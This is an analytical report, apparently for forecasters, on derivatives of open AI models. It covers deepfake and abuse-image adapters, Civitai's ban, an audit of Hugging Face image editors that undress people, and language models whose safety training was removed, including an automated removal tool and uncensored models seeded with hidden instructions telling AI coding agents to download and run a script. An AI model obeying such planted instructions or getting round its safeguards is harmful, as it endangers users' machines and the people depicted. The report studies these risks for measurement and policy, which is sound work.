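Public hubs are a poor place to measure AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, because the people who make them mostly share them elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such images and works to get them removed, reported in October 2023 on one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation found that offenders relied on openly available models, which they could run and fine-tune offline. In 2024 it reported that offenders were also sharing models fine-tuned to generate images of known victims.

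This is strong evidence that people used derivatives for this purpose, since someone has to train a model of a particular victim on pictures of that victim. It is weak evidence of how the total divides between open and closed models, because the forum was one community and both reports came out before good open image editors were common.

Civitai seems to have enforced its rules on children better than its rules on adults. It reported blocking about 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and his co-authors found no models on the site intended for realistic pictures of minors. Hugging Face did less well at least once. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described a model for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance that had been on the site for almost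 five months.

Wagner and Cetinic read the training captions stored in many of the most downloaded adapters and found terms for sexualised depictions of young children in 5.6% of those with readable captions. The terms show what kind of picture some of these adapters learned from. They don't show what the makers intended, because much of the wording comes from automatic captioning software that learned its vocabulary from an anime site.

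### Civitai's ban on models of real people

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, under pressure from its payment processors. No law or technical change forced the decision, so the ban offers a rare chance to see what happens to derivatives after a large hub removes them.

404 Media, using data from Wagner and Cetinic, reported that at least 50,000 models disappeared. Hawkins and his co-authors had counted 34,439 at the end of 2024. Most of the difference is growth, since at 2,400 new models a month the total would have reached about 45,000 by mid-May. Faster uploading, or models without the "Celebrity" tag, could account for the rest.

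By July the journalist had matched more than 5,000 of the deleted models to copies on Hugging Face, where users had given them neutral names such as "Test model". The share with a known public copy about two months after the ban was therefore at least

5,000 / 50,000 = 10%

This count is a lower bound. The search covered only one site, so it missed copies on other hubs, file-sharing services and private computers. It also found only copies that could be matched to the list of deleted models, and volunteers were still uploading more at the time.

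The number of files that survived somewhere is probably much higher than 10%. Suppose each person who downloaded a model had a chance q of keeping it, independently of the others. With n downloads, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The "Celebrity" models had an average of 433 downloads each. Even if only one downloader in a hundred kept the file, a model with that many downloads would have a 98.7% chance of at least one copy surviving its removal. With 50 downloads, the chance would be about 40%. Downloads are very uneven and some come from automated programs, so the average is a poor guide to a typical model, but at least one copy of a popular model is almost certain to survive.

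However, copies saved on private hard drives are of little use to people who don't know they exist. Before the ban, anyone could search Civitai for a name and find a model with sample pictures. Searching Hugging Face for the same name did not bring up the re-uploaded copies. The ban may well have greatly reduced casual use while destroying very few files. Download figures for the copies would help settle this, but nobody seems to have published them.

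Public copies may also be more vulnerable to removal than the 10% suggests. Transformer found that a handful of accounts had uploaded much of the material, so a hub could remove thousands of models at once by banning those accounts. Hugging Face removed some of the models the journalists reported, but as of 24 July others were still up and it had not banned the main uploaders.

Civitai probably made survival easier by hinting at stricter rules and then giving uploaders a short period of notice. Volunteers had begun organising an archive after the first hints, before the announcement. A forecaster should therefore treat 10% as the minimum for a removal that people saw coming, and expect a different figure for a sudden one.

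Some of the activity may have moved to forums. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied 282,154 posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, from threads about making sexual images of real people. Mentions of models, adapters and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the paper links to Civitai's ban.

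That link is weak. The data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no earlier level to compare with. They cover only 22 days of June, so even at a constant daily rate, July's count would be 41% higher than June's. In May, the United States had also passed a law against sharing such images, so the ban was not the only change.

### The audit of Hugging Face's image editors

The adapters above add a person's likeness to a model that makes pictures from text. Newer image-editing models change an existing photograph as the user asks. They need only one picture of the person and no training on that person.

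*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, tested the open models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face in June 2026. Spaces are web pages where anyone can run a model without installing it. Each model was given an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven of the nine complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

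The audit doesn't name the nine models or say which were derivatives, though news reports presented the result as a finding about what Hugging Face's users upload. Some were probably unmodified base models, since developers such as Qwen and Black Forest Labs publish open image editors themselves. The result is evidence about open editors as a group, and it can't show that fine-tuning made them comply.

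The audit also used a language model to search the source code of popular Spaces for filters. The search covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Margaret Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Only 3%, or about 15, checked the pictures they produced, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. If a Space relies on an outside service, that service's filters might not appear in the Space's code, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

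To see what people actually ask for, the researchers put up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week, and 73% were sexual. Converted to rough numbers, the results were:

- 789 sexual requests
- 655 of those to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, about 95% of them women
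- 53 sexual requests that targeted a minor

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the Spaces for sexual use. But it could also be too high, because someone who gets an error may reword the request, and each new wording counts separately. People whom Gemini or ChatGPT have refused also have more reason to try an unfamiliar page than people with ordinary tasks, who can use those services. The figure describes visitors to a few Spaces in one week and shouldn't be applied to open image editors in general. Even so, 53 requests about children in a week is a lot for pages that nobody had promoted.

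The targets also differ from those of the adapters. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, although some of the unknown faces may have been AI-generated. Adapters suit famous people because there are plenty of pictures to train on and other users want the result. An image editor works equally well on a classmate or a colleague, so counts of public adapters miss most of the people this newer kind of abuse can target.

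Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use, but told Wired that filtering requests or scanning images across the whole platform was not technically possible. In an August update to the web page for its audit, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to produce such images. Both statements could be true, because testing each Space occasionally is much easier than checking every request. Hugging Face could therefore find many of the worst tools without monitoring every user.

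### Which of these harms needed derivatives

For most people on Civitai's list, reproducing their face in any scene required a derivative model. Stable Diffusion could already draw some very famous faces, but it had not learned the face of a streamer with a few thousand followers, just as it had not learned the dog in the DreamBooth case. The same applies to the fine-tuned models of abuse victims that the Internet Watch Foundation described.

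Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai the single-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, showed the same bias less strongly. The test was small, and several of the Civitai models were built to make erotic pictures, but it suggests that derivatives strengthened a tendency the base models already had.

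People no longer need a derivative, or even an open model, to undress someone in a photograph. In January 2026, xAI announced restrictions on image generation by its closed model Grok after people used it to make sexual deepfakes. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a Wired investigation, reports that dozens of such images of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website in June. A company that runs its own model can still add safeguards after launch, but the Grok case shows that it may do so late or poorly.

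The 4chan data allow a rough comparison of sources. Of 10,009 mentions of models, 1,295 were of Grok (closed), 1,167 were of Stable Diffusion (open), and 1,049 were of the most popular fine-tune made for this purpose, so the three types were about equally prominent by name. But users in the same threads mentioned LoRA adapters 13,834 times, and adapters were their most common request. Medeiros and colleagues note that experienced users there dislike commercial services and teach newcomers to run models themselves, so this community probably relies on derivatives more than most.

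The same researchers found a different market on Reddit, where 3,683 posts in six forums about sexual AI images mentioned paid apps that undress people in photographs. Two-thirds of those posts contained a link that could earn the poster a reward. The apps' developers rarely disclose which models they use. Some may use open derivatives, in which case counts of downloads or adapters would not show how many people the derivatives reach.

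Without derivatives, there would have been far fewer reusable models of particular people between 2022 and 2025. Whether there would also be fewer photographs altered to undress people in 2026 is much less clear, because several unmodified models can probably produce them and at least one closed service has done so. For the next open image editor, the most useful evidence about this harm will be whether the model refuses a plain request to undress someone, which can be tested on release day. Adapter counts will come months later and will reflect the popularity of particular celebrities more than the extent of this harm.

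## Language models with their safety training removed

Most developers of open language models train them to refuse some requests, such as how to build a bomb. Other people publish derivatives that no longer refuse, usually labeled "uncensored". Published counts of these derivatives range from about 3,500 to 11,600. The counts show that anyone can get one, but there is much less evidence of what people do with them.

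The label "safety training removed" is mostly accurate, though a typical model with that label still refuses some harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) put 55 harmful requests to a sample of these models, which complied with 69% of them, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. It counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, even if the answer was useless. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) instead had GPT-5 judge the answers and found 80% compliance in 20 modified models, compared with 19% in unmodified ones.

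### What the counts include

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) looked for safety-removed models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 17,727 repositories by searching for 55 terms and going through the uploads of 15 busy accounts. GPT-5 sorted these and rejected 30% as false matches. The rest were 3,471 original safety-removed models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

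Lin and colleagues had already found 11,598 models by July 2025, but they counted any language model without adequate safeguards, including base models that never had safety training, such as the original Mistral 7B. They gathered 17,104 candidates, linked each one to its parent models and training data, and trained a program to infer from these links which models lacked safeguards. Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 (75%) were compressed copies.

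*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer, gives a third figure. In July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with one of three common labels for models with their safety training removed.

| Count | Period covered | Total | What it includes | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598 | Any language model without adequate safeguards, and copies | Search terms, then inference from related models and data |
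| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 8,608 | Language models that match a keyword, and copies | Keywords, including "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies | Models whose safety training someone deliberately removed | Keywords and known accounts, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Stokel-Walker | Online in July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with one of three labels | Labels on the hub |

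The two large studies agree fairly well on the number of originals. Without the compressed copies and 744 merges, Lin and colleagues' total falls to about 2,200. 10a Labs found an average of 89 originals a month before November 2025, or about 1,600 over the eighteen months both studies cover. Models from 2022 and 2023, and base models that never had safety training, could easily account for the difference of about 600.

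The two studies agree less well on the number of copies, since Lin and colleagues had found more by mid-2025 than 10a Labs had by March 2026. Lin and colleagues' wider definition probably explains this difference too, because it includes every compressed version of an ordinary model like Mistral 7B. The July 2026 total is lower than the total a year earlier, but this doesn't indicate a decline, because the later count relies on labels that many uploaders don't use and leaves out deleted models.

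Label counts also don't give a reliable growth rate. An NPR report, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), put the number of models with just one of the three labels at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The count for all three labels two months later was only about 500 higher, so the two journalists probably searched in different ways.

The definition has an even larger effect on downloads. Lin and colleagues' average of 15,461 per model implies about 179 million in total. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases that nobody had stripped of safeguards, and these alone had about 73 million. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular Qwen model at the time. Five accounts had 61% of them. (The paper's abstract attributes that share to the top 5% of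 accounts, which would be about 65.)

### The rise after automation

Removing a language model's safety training used to take specialist knowledge. In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automates the work. The number of original models published with their safety training removed rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before the release to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had published at least one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

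The tool probably caused most of this rise, but not all of it. It accounted for 132 originals in November 2025, or 55.5% of that month's output, and for 54% in early 2026. At 54%, about 183 of the 338 models a month came from the tool and 155 from other methods, so output by other methods also rose well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have come from the tool, because 38% of the originals in the study were published without the name of the program that made them. But the average of 89 covers almost two years of growth, and output just before the tool appeared was probably higher. The tool's effect was therefore likely smaller than the nearly fourfold rise suggests.

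Lin and colleagues report a steeper increase, from 42 models a month in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. These figures include copies, so they can't be combined with the series that counts only originals. The closest match in 10a Labs' data is its count of all uploads, which peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. Hugging Face as a whole also grew about tenfold between early 2023 and early 2025, so much of the earlier rise reflects growth in uploads of every kind.

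### Why repackaging defeats removal

On average, each original has 2.4 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on home computers. If a hub deletes the original, about 70% of the repositories that carry the model remain:

2.4 / (1 + 2.4) ≈ 0.7

In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed copies complied with 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they were made from.

Only 24% of the accounts that remove models' safety training and publish the results also publish repackaged copies, so banning one of these accounts usually leaves the copies online. By mid-2025, Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hubs.

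Copies are spread unevenly across the originals. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. Many originals may have none, and deleting one of those would remove it from the hub entirely. The average of 2.4 is the number of copies divided by the number of originals, but some copies must come from models published before 2024, which the study left out, so the true average is probably a little lower.

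Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the owner of one says he belongs to the same team as the largest account. 10a Labs concludes that acting against these accounts would affect far more of the supply than acting against the many people who make originals. Something close to this happened after the study's data collection ended, when one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs writes that these copies persist elsewhere, but does not say how many it found. Someone else can also repeat the conversion if the original is still online. Removal might still reduce casual use, as Civitai's ban on models of real people probably did.

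Hugging Face rarely tries to take down models that have had their safety training removed. Its content policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but that rule may not cover a model that only refuses fewer requests. In early October 2026, the site took down one developer's version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, which the developer had advertised for cyberattacks. The developer's other safety-removed version of GLM-5.3 was still on the site in November, according to Stokel-Walker, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had treated the two differently.

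### Why applications followed easy installation

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a safety-removed model. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared, so the later jump in the number of models can't have started it.

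According to 10a Labs, the way developers install these models changed in mid-2025. A popular program for running models at home has its own catalogue, and a developer can add a model from it to an application with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this program, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Of all the applications, 30% use one family of models, which the catalogue offers by default.

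An application needs only one model that works, so a developer writing a chatbot gains little from having 3,000 to choose from instead of 1,000, but saves hours if the model installs automatically. A model available only in its original, uncompressed form may be too large for the developer's users to run.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly that the dates match. AI coding assistants also improved greatly in 2025, which made small programs of every kind easier to write. 10a Labs did not compare these applications with others that use ordinary open models, so it is hard to say how much of the growth was specific to safety-removed models. The data also end about four months after the tool appeared, too early to rule out a later effect on applications.

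### How soon the first version appears

No study seems to have measured the delay between a model's release and the first version with its safety training removed. For a few models, public reports put an upper limit on that delay.

| Base model | Weights released | Earliest dated version | Delay | What the version was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 18 February 2025 | At most 29 days | A company's version without Chinese political censorship |
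| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | About 13 August 2025 | At most 8 days or so | A researcher's return to plain text prediction |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | Early October 2026 | At most about 6 weeks | A version advertised for cyberattacks |

The first two versions fit this category only loosely, because their makers had other aims. But Lin and colleagues count the DeepSeek-R1 version, and VentureBeat described the gpt-oss version as giving freer and "more uncensored" answers.

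The GLM-5.3 limit runs from the release date in noze's *GLM-5.3* to when Hugging Face took the version down. Somebody must have uploaded it before then, perhaps weeks before.

The true delays are probably much shorter. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, the blogger thezvi guessed in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that its safety training would probably not survive two days of attempts to remove it. 10a Labs has better evidence from the period after removal was automated. A single account used the new tool on 72 families of base models in 79 days, nearly one a day. At that pace, one person could cover every notable release of a modest size within days.

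Creation dates on Hugging Face could give firmer figures, but a researcher would also have to test the earliest version, because a label alone doesn't prove the safety training is gone.

The delay matters less when the released model rarely refuses. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the original model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but CAISI (2026), a US government centre, reached a similar conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allow it to help develop attacks on software. For models like these, counting the versions with safety training removed understates how much unrestricted help is available.

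### What "malicious" means in these studies

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". 10a Labs classified all the others as ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications.

The last part of the definition seems important. The study found 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 applications for sexual role-play or stories, or 358 in total. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must be something else, such as general chatbots. And many security tools are for people who test their own systems.

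A language model did the classifying in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand. This can distort the share even when the classifier is usually right. If it recognises a fraction h of the truly malicious applications and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, the true share is

t = (0.25 − f) / (h − f)

With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, t is about 19%. These error rates are hypothetical, because 10a Labs did not measure its own. Judging what a program is for is harder than spotting a refusal, which language models can do very accurately. In Sokhansanj's study, GPT-5 judged whether a model had complied in each of 300 answers and agreed with Sokhansanj on 99.7% of them.

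Lin and colleagues found a much lower share when they had two security professionals read the code and descriptions. The professionals judged 14 (6%) of 229 GitHub applications that used models on the researchers' list to be malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. The researchers also found 43 malicious websites. Most offered the same thing, but ten helped with hacking or malicious code. The total is 57, although the paper's abstract refers to "hundreds of malicious applications". The two shares can't show a rise from 6% to 25%, because the studies searched for different models and used different criteria to classify what they found.

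Neither share is a good measure of how many people use these programs. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. That is an average of about seven each, and a group of 109 applications had more than a third of the total.

### What people want from these models

The models' stated purposes suggest that sexual content is a much larger source of demand than crime. Among Lin and colleagues' models, 3,446 had descriptions or tags that mentioned sexual role-play, while only 413 had ones that mentioned offensive cybersecurity. General uncensored use was the most common category, with 5,056 models. A model could count in more than one category, and people planning a crime have little reason to announce it. But these counts are consistent with the applications, among which ordinary chatbots are the largest group and document-processing tools are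 as common as security tools.

Security researchers have reason to want such a model, because an ordinary one may refuse to examine malware or explain how an attack works. Police could also use one to simulate a terrorist attack, according to the NPR report. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the developer of the automated tool says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He offers no figures and has an obvious interest in making that claim. He also objects in principle to a few large companies deciding what a model may say. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics quoted in the same article, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

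### Documented crimes and attacks

Developers of closed models report some of the misuse they detect, but nobody monitors a model on a private computer, so the public record contains fewer reports of misuse for open models than for closed ones.

The best-documented abuse involves a commercial erotic role-play website with a reported 14,000 active users, which Lin and colleagues traced to two models with their safety training removed. Journalists had reported that the site hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. The operator began removing these prompts, but some users rewrote theirs to get around the rules.

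The same researchers collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned models on their list. Twenty advertised applications for purposes such as hacking or erotic role-play, and the other twelve mostly gave advice on setting up such a model. The listings show interest among criminals, but not that anyone used the models to commit a crime. Criminals also didn't always need a derivative, since one early chatbot sold on such forums reportedly ran on GPT-J, a base model that never had safety training.

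The NPR report has several similar anecdotes. In a chat room for supporters of Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. A member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for the automated tool. There is no evidence that an attack or fraud followed in either case. NPR notes that people have used ordinary chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence, so even if an attack had followed, a model without safety training might not have been essential to it.

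Tests show that serious harm is possible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview managed 56. But *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM Report, as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October 2026, six weeks after its release. Six weeks is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so this is only weak evidence that the model is doing little harm.

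The clearest recent attack targeted people who downloaded models with their safety training removed. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face that found five malicious ones. All five were advertised as "uncensored" (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). Two contained a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI coding agents download and run a script.

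The title's figure of 2,400 "victims" is a count of downloads, of which there were 2,428. The two models with the Windows program had 1,946 downloads, but the attacker did not add the part that triggers the program until 26 November, a day before the report came out. Most people who downloaded these models therefore got a file that could not yet infect their computers in the intended way. Hugging Face had disabled all five models by 29 November. That day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an exact copy of one of the files in another catalogue, where it had 173 downloads and was still available.

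## Forecasting what will follow the next open release

Bhandari and colleagues counted fine-tunes month by month after each base model's release, but they left out other kinds of derivative and their data stop in early 2025. A forecaster therefore has to combine partial evidence with judgement. The forecaster first estimates when open models will have the ability in question, then chooses comparable past releases, and finally writes questions that a stranger could resolve.

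### When an ability reaches derivatives

New abilities usually appear in closed models first. A rough date for a useful derivative with the same ability is

T = C + L + D

Here C is the date when closed models gain the ability, L is how long open models lag behind closed ones, and D is how long outsiders take to turn an open model into a useful derivative.

Recent estimates of the lag, L, are close to one another. Hugging Face's autumn report put it at two to five months, according to 凤凰网. Epoch AI found that it has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A year earlier, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* had said only that the lag was under a year.

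Mozilla's figure also shows what the lag means in practice. The length of task that closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so at any moment they could manage tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open models could. When the best closed model handles 12-hour tasks, the best open one handles tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the gap would disappear about 11 months after the September 2026 report. Dborin's straight-line forecast of the same event has already failed, so this one deserves little weight.

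Lags measured on release day are too short for most forecasts. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a closed model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. These figures apply only to scores that an open model had just reached. Kimi K3's weights came out around 27 July 2026, so a closed model had reached its score around 23 April. If that closed model scored even slightly higher than K3, open models still lacked some of its ability in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived on 4 November, 195 days after the closed model. Unless another open model matched the closed model sooner, the lag for that extra ability was 195 days rather than 95.

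The lag of any single model is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a capability score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already beaten it in August 2025, more than eight months earlier. If it is at the top, Kimi K2.6 was ahead of every closed model released before it in Epoch AI's data. The average lag over many models is more reliable.

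An average can hide large differences between subjects. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, compared with 74% for the leading closed model. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% (凤凰网). Forecasters should therefore assume a much longer lag for open models in scientific work than in coding.

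The second delay, D, depends on the kind of derivative. A version that refuses less may take days, while the specialised coding models Composer 2 and DaisyRose took two to three months. Suppose closed models first pass some test on 1 January 2027, L is between two and six months, and D is between one and three. The midpoints add up to six months. If the two delays are independent, both are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, so their uncertainties combine as

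√(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 months

That gives a range of 3.8 to 8.2 months, or late April to early September 2027.

This date applies to the best open models, which are often too large for a home computer. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below. Home users will therefore get each ability later, though it is unclear how many months later.

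### Choosing the reference class

The developer's following probably affects a derivative forecast more than anything else visible on release day. For example, a new Qwen model of about 30 billion parameters might attract 320 to 950 derivatives in its first 90 days. This range assumes that the whole Qwen family keeps gaining derivatives at the 2026 rate of 180 to 210 a day, or 16,200 to 18,900 over 90 days, and that the new model gets 2% to 5% of them. That share is a rough estimate based on downloads. Qwen3.5-35B had 5.0 million in its first 30 days, about 3% of the 153.6 million that Lambert and Brand recorded for the family in February 2026.

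Meta's and Google's models each attract about a tenth of new derivatives, compared with 40% to 69% for Qwen, which suggests roughly 26 to 53 a day for each company. Both publish fewer models than Qwen, so one new release might get 5% to 15% of its company's total. IBM has a smaller following among hobbyists, and its Granite 3.1 had 18 models derived directly from it.

| Reference class | Basis of the estimate | Derivatives after 90 days |
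|---|---|---|
| New Qwen model | 2–5% of the family's total | 320–950 |
| New Google or Meta model | 5–15% of the family's total | 120–720 |
| New model from a developer with a small following | Granite 3.1 | Under 20 |

The percentages are guesses, and the shares for Google and Meta come from a count that leaves out repackaged copies. But no plausible change to these figures would make the first and last rows overlap.

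To turn such a range into a probability, a forecaster can assume that the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. If m is the median estimate, the chance of at least x derivatives is

P(N ≥ x) = 1 − Φ(ln(x/m)/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and σ measures the uncertainty. If a forecaster is 80% sure that the count will fall between m/k and m × k, σ is ln k / 1.28. With k = 3, σ is about 0.86.

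This gives a rough answer to the earlier question of whether Qwen4-35B-A3B would have 500 derivatives on 1 March 2027, not quite 90 days after its release. With a median of 550, near the middle of the Qwen range, the probability is 54%. With a median of 290, near the middle of the Google and Meta range, it would be 26%. For a developer like IBM, it would be close to zero.

A stricter licence would probably lower these figures less than a change of developer would, since many people built on FLUX.1-dev despite its non-commercial licence. Size matters mainly when it stops people from running or training the model. Tools matter most for versions with the safeguards removed. A free program has automated that removal since late 2025, so the time these versions took to appear before then is a poor guide to the next release.

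### A model with 30 billion parameters

Suppose Qwen, Google or Meta publishes a text model of about 30 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence between 1 January and 31 March 2027. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 15 gigabytes, so a good home graphics card could hold it.

An outsider has about a 90% chance of uploading a compressed or converted copy within 24 hours of the release, and about a 98% chance within a week. The main risk to this forecast is an unusual internal design, because someone would have to add support for it to llama.cpp before anyone could make a working GGUF copy.

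*First safety-removed version.* If such versions appear at random with an average wait of τ days, the chance of at least one within t days is

P = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

A wait of three days (τ = 3) seems reasonable. After automation, people published about 11 original safety-removed models a day, and one account covered nearly one new model family a day. But 41% of the repositories in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* are for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so a 30-billion-parameter model may not be people's first choice. With τ = 3, the chance is 90% within a week and almost 100% within 30 days. A 30-day forecast of 97% allows for the possibility that the model refuses so little that nobody bothers to make a safety-removed version.

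The median forecast for the number of derivative models 90 days after release is about 400, between the figures for Qwen and for Google or Meta. The 80% range is 100 to 1,500.

*Derivatives after 30 and 365 days.* Lambert and Brand give downloads after 30 and 90 days for ten recent models. The 90-day figure was between 1.5 and 7.4 times the 30-day one, with a median of 3.4. The ratio for derivatives is probably somewhat lower, because programs keep downloading a model long after people have stopped adapting it. Dividing the 90-day forecast by about 2.7 gives 150 derivatives after 30 days, with a range of 35 to 600. Only three of the ten models had 180-day figures, which were 1.3 to 2.1 times their 90-day figures. The one-year forecast is therefore less certain, with a median of 1,000 derivatives and a range of 150 to 5,000.

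### A model above a trillion parameters

By contrast, a freely downloadable model with more than a trillion parameters, from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI, takes up over 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter.

Forecasters should count time from the release of the weights, which may not be the day of the announcement. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes recording four dates for each model: its announcement, first hosted access, the release of its weights, and when a given kind of user can run it. People could use Kimi K3 online from its announcement on 16 July 2026, eleven days before the weights came out. In that time, outsiders could already train smaller models on its answers, so such models can appear before the first derivative built from the weights.

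Repackaged copies should still appear quickly. GGUF copies of Kimi K3 appeared within about four days. 华尔街见闻, summarising Hugging Face's summer report, notes that better compression tools now bring large models to local machines sooner. The chance that someone outside the developer posts a repackaged copy is about 50% within a day of release and 90% within a week.

Safety-removed versions will probably take longer, because few people can load the whole model to change it. The earliest dated example appeared at most about four weeks after release for DeepSeek-R1 and at most about six weeks after for GLM-5.3. With an average wait of 30 days, the formula gives a 21% chance of a safety-removed version within a week, 63% within 30 days, and 95% within 90 days. For 90 days, 85% is more sensible because there might never be one.

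The February 2026 shares are a useful guide to the number of derivatives. Qwen had 69% of new derivatives, and all other Chinese developers together had about 1%. If that ratio holds, those other developers will together gain about three a day, or 235 to 274 in 90 days. One prominent new model might get 10% to 30% of these, or 24 to 82. Adding some repackaged copies, which the February shares exclude, gives a median of about 50.

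Downloads can mislead a forecast of derivatives. After 90 days, Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, had 10.4 million downloads, and Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 3 had 5.9 million. A forecaster relying on downloads would expect Kimi K2.5 to have more derivatives, but it is likely to have several times fewer than Nemotron Nano 3.

| Question | 30 billion parameters | Over a trillion parameters |
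|---|---|---|
| Outside repackaged copy within 24 hours | 90% | 50% |
| Outside repackaged copy within 7 days | 98% | 90% |
| Safety-removed version within 7 days | 90% | 21% |
| Safety-removed version within 30 days | 97% | 63% |
| Derivatives after 30 days | 150 (35–600) | 20 (6–70) |
| Derivatives after 90 days | 400 (100–1,500) | 50 (15–170) |
| Derivatives after 365 days | 1,000 (150–5,000) | 110 (20–600) |

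The figures in brackets are 80% ranges. All of these are judgements based on thin evidence, especially for the larger model.

The larger model could have important descendants even if the count is low. Cursor's Composer 2 and Harvey's Tenet both came out within about two months of their base models, and neither company had to publish its weights to sell a product. A separate forecast should therefore cover whether any company will publicly name the larger model as the base of a product or a published model within 90 days. A probability of 65% seems reasonable. The known cases suggest a higher probability, but people remember the models that companies built on and forget the rest.

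### Rules for scoring

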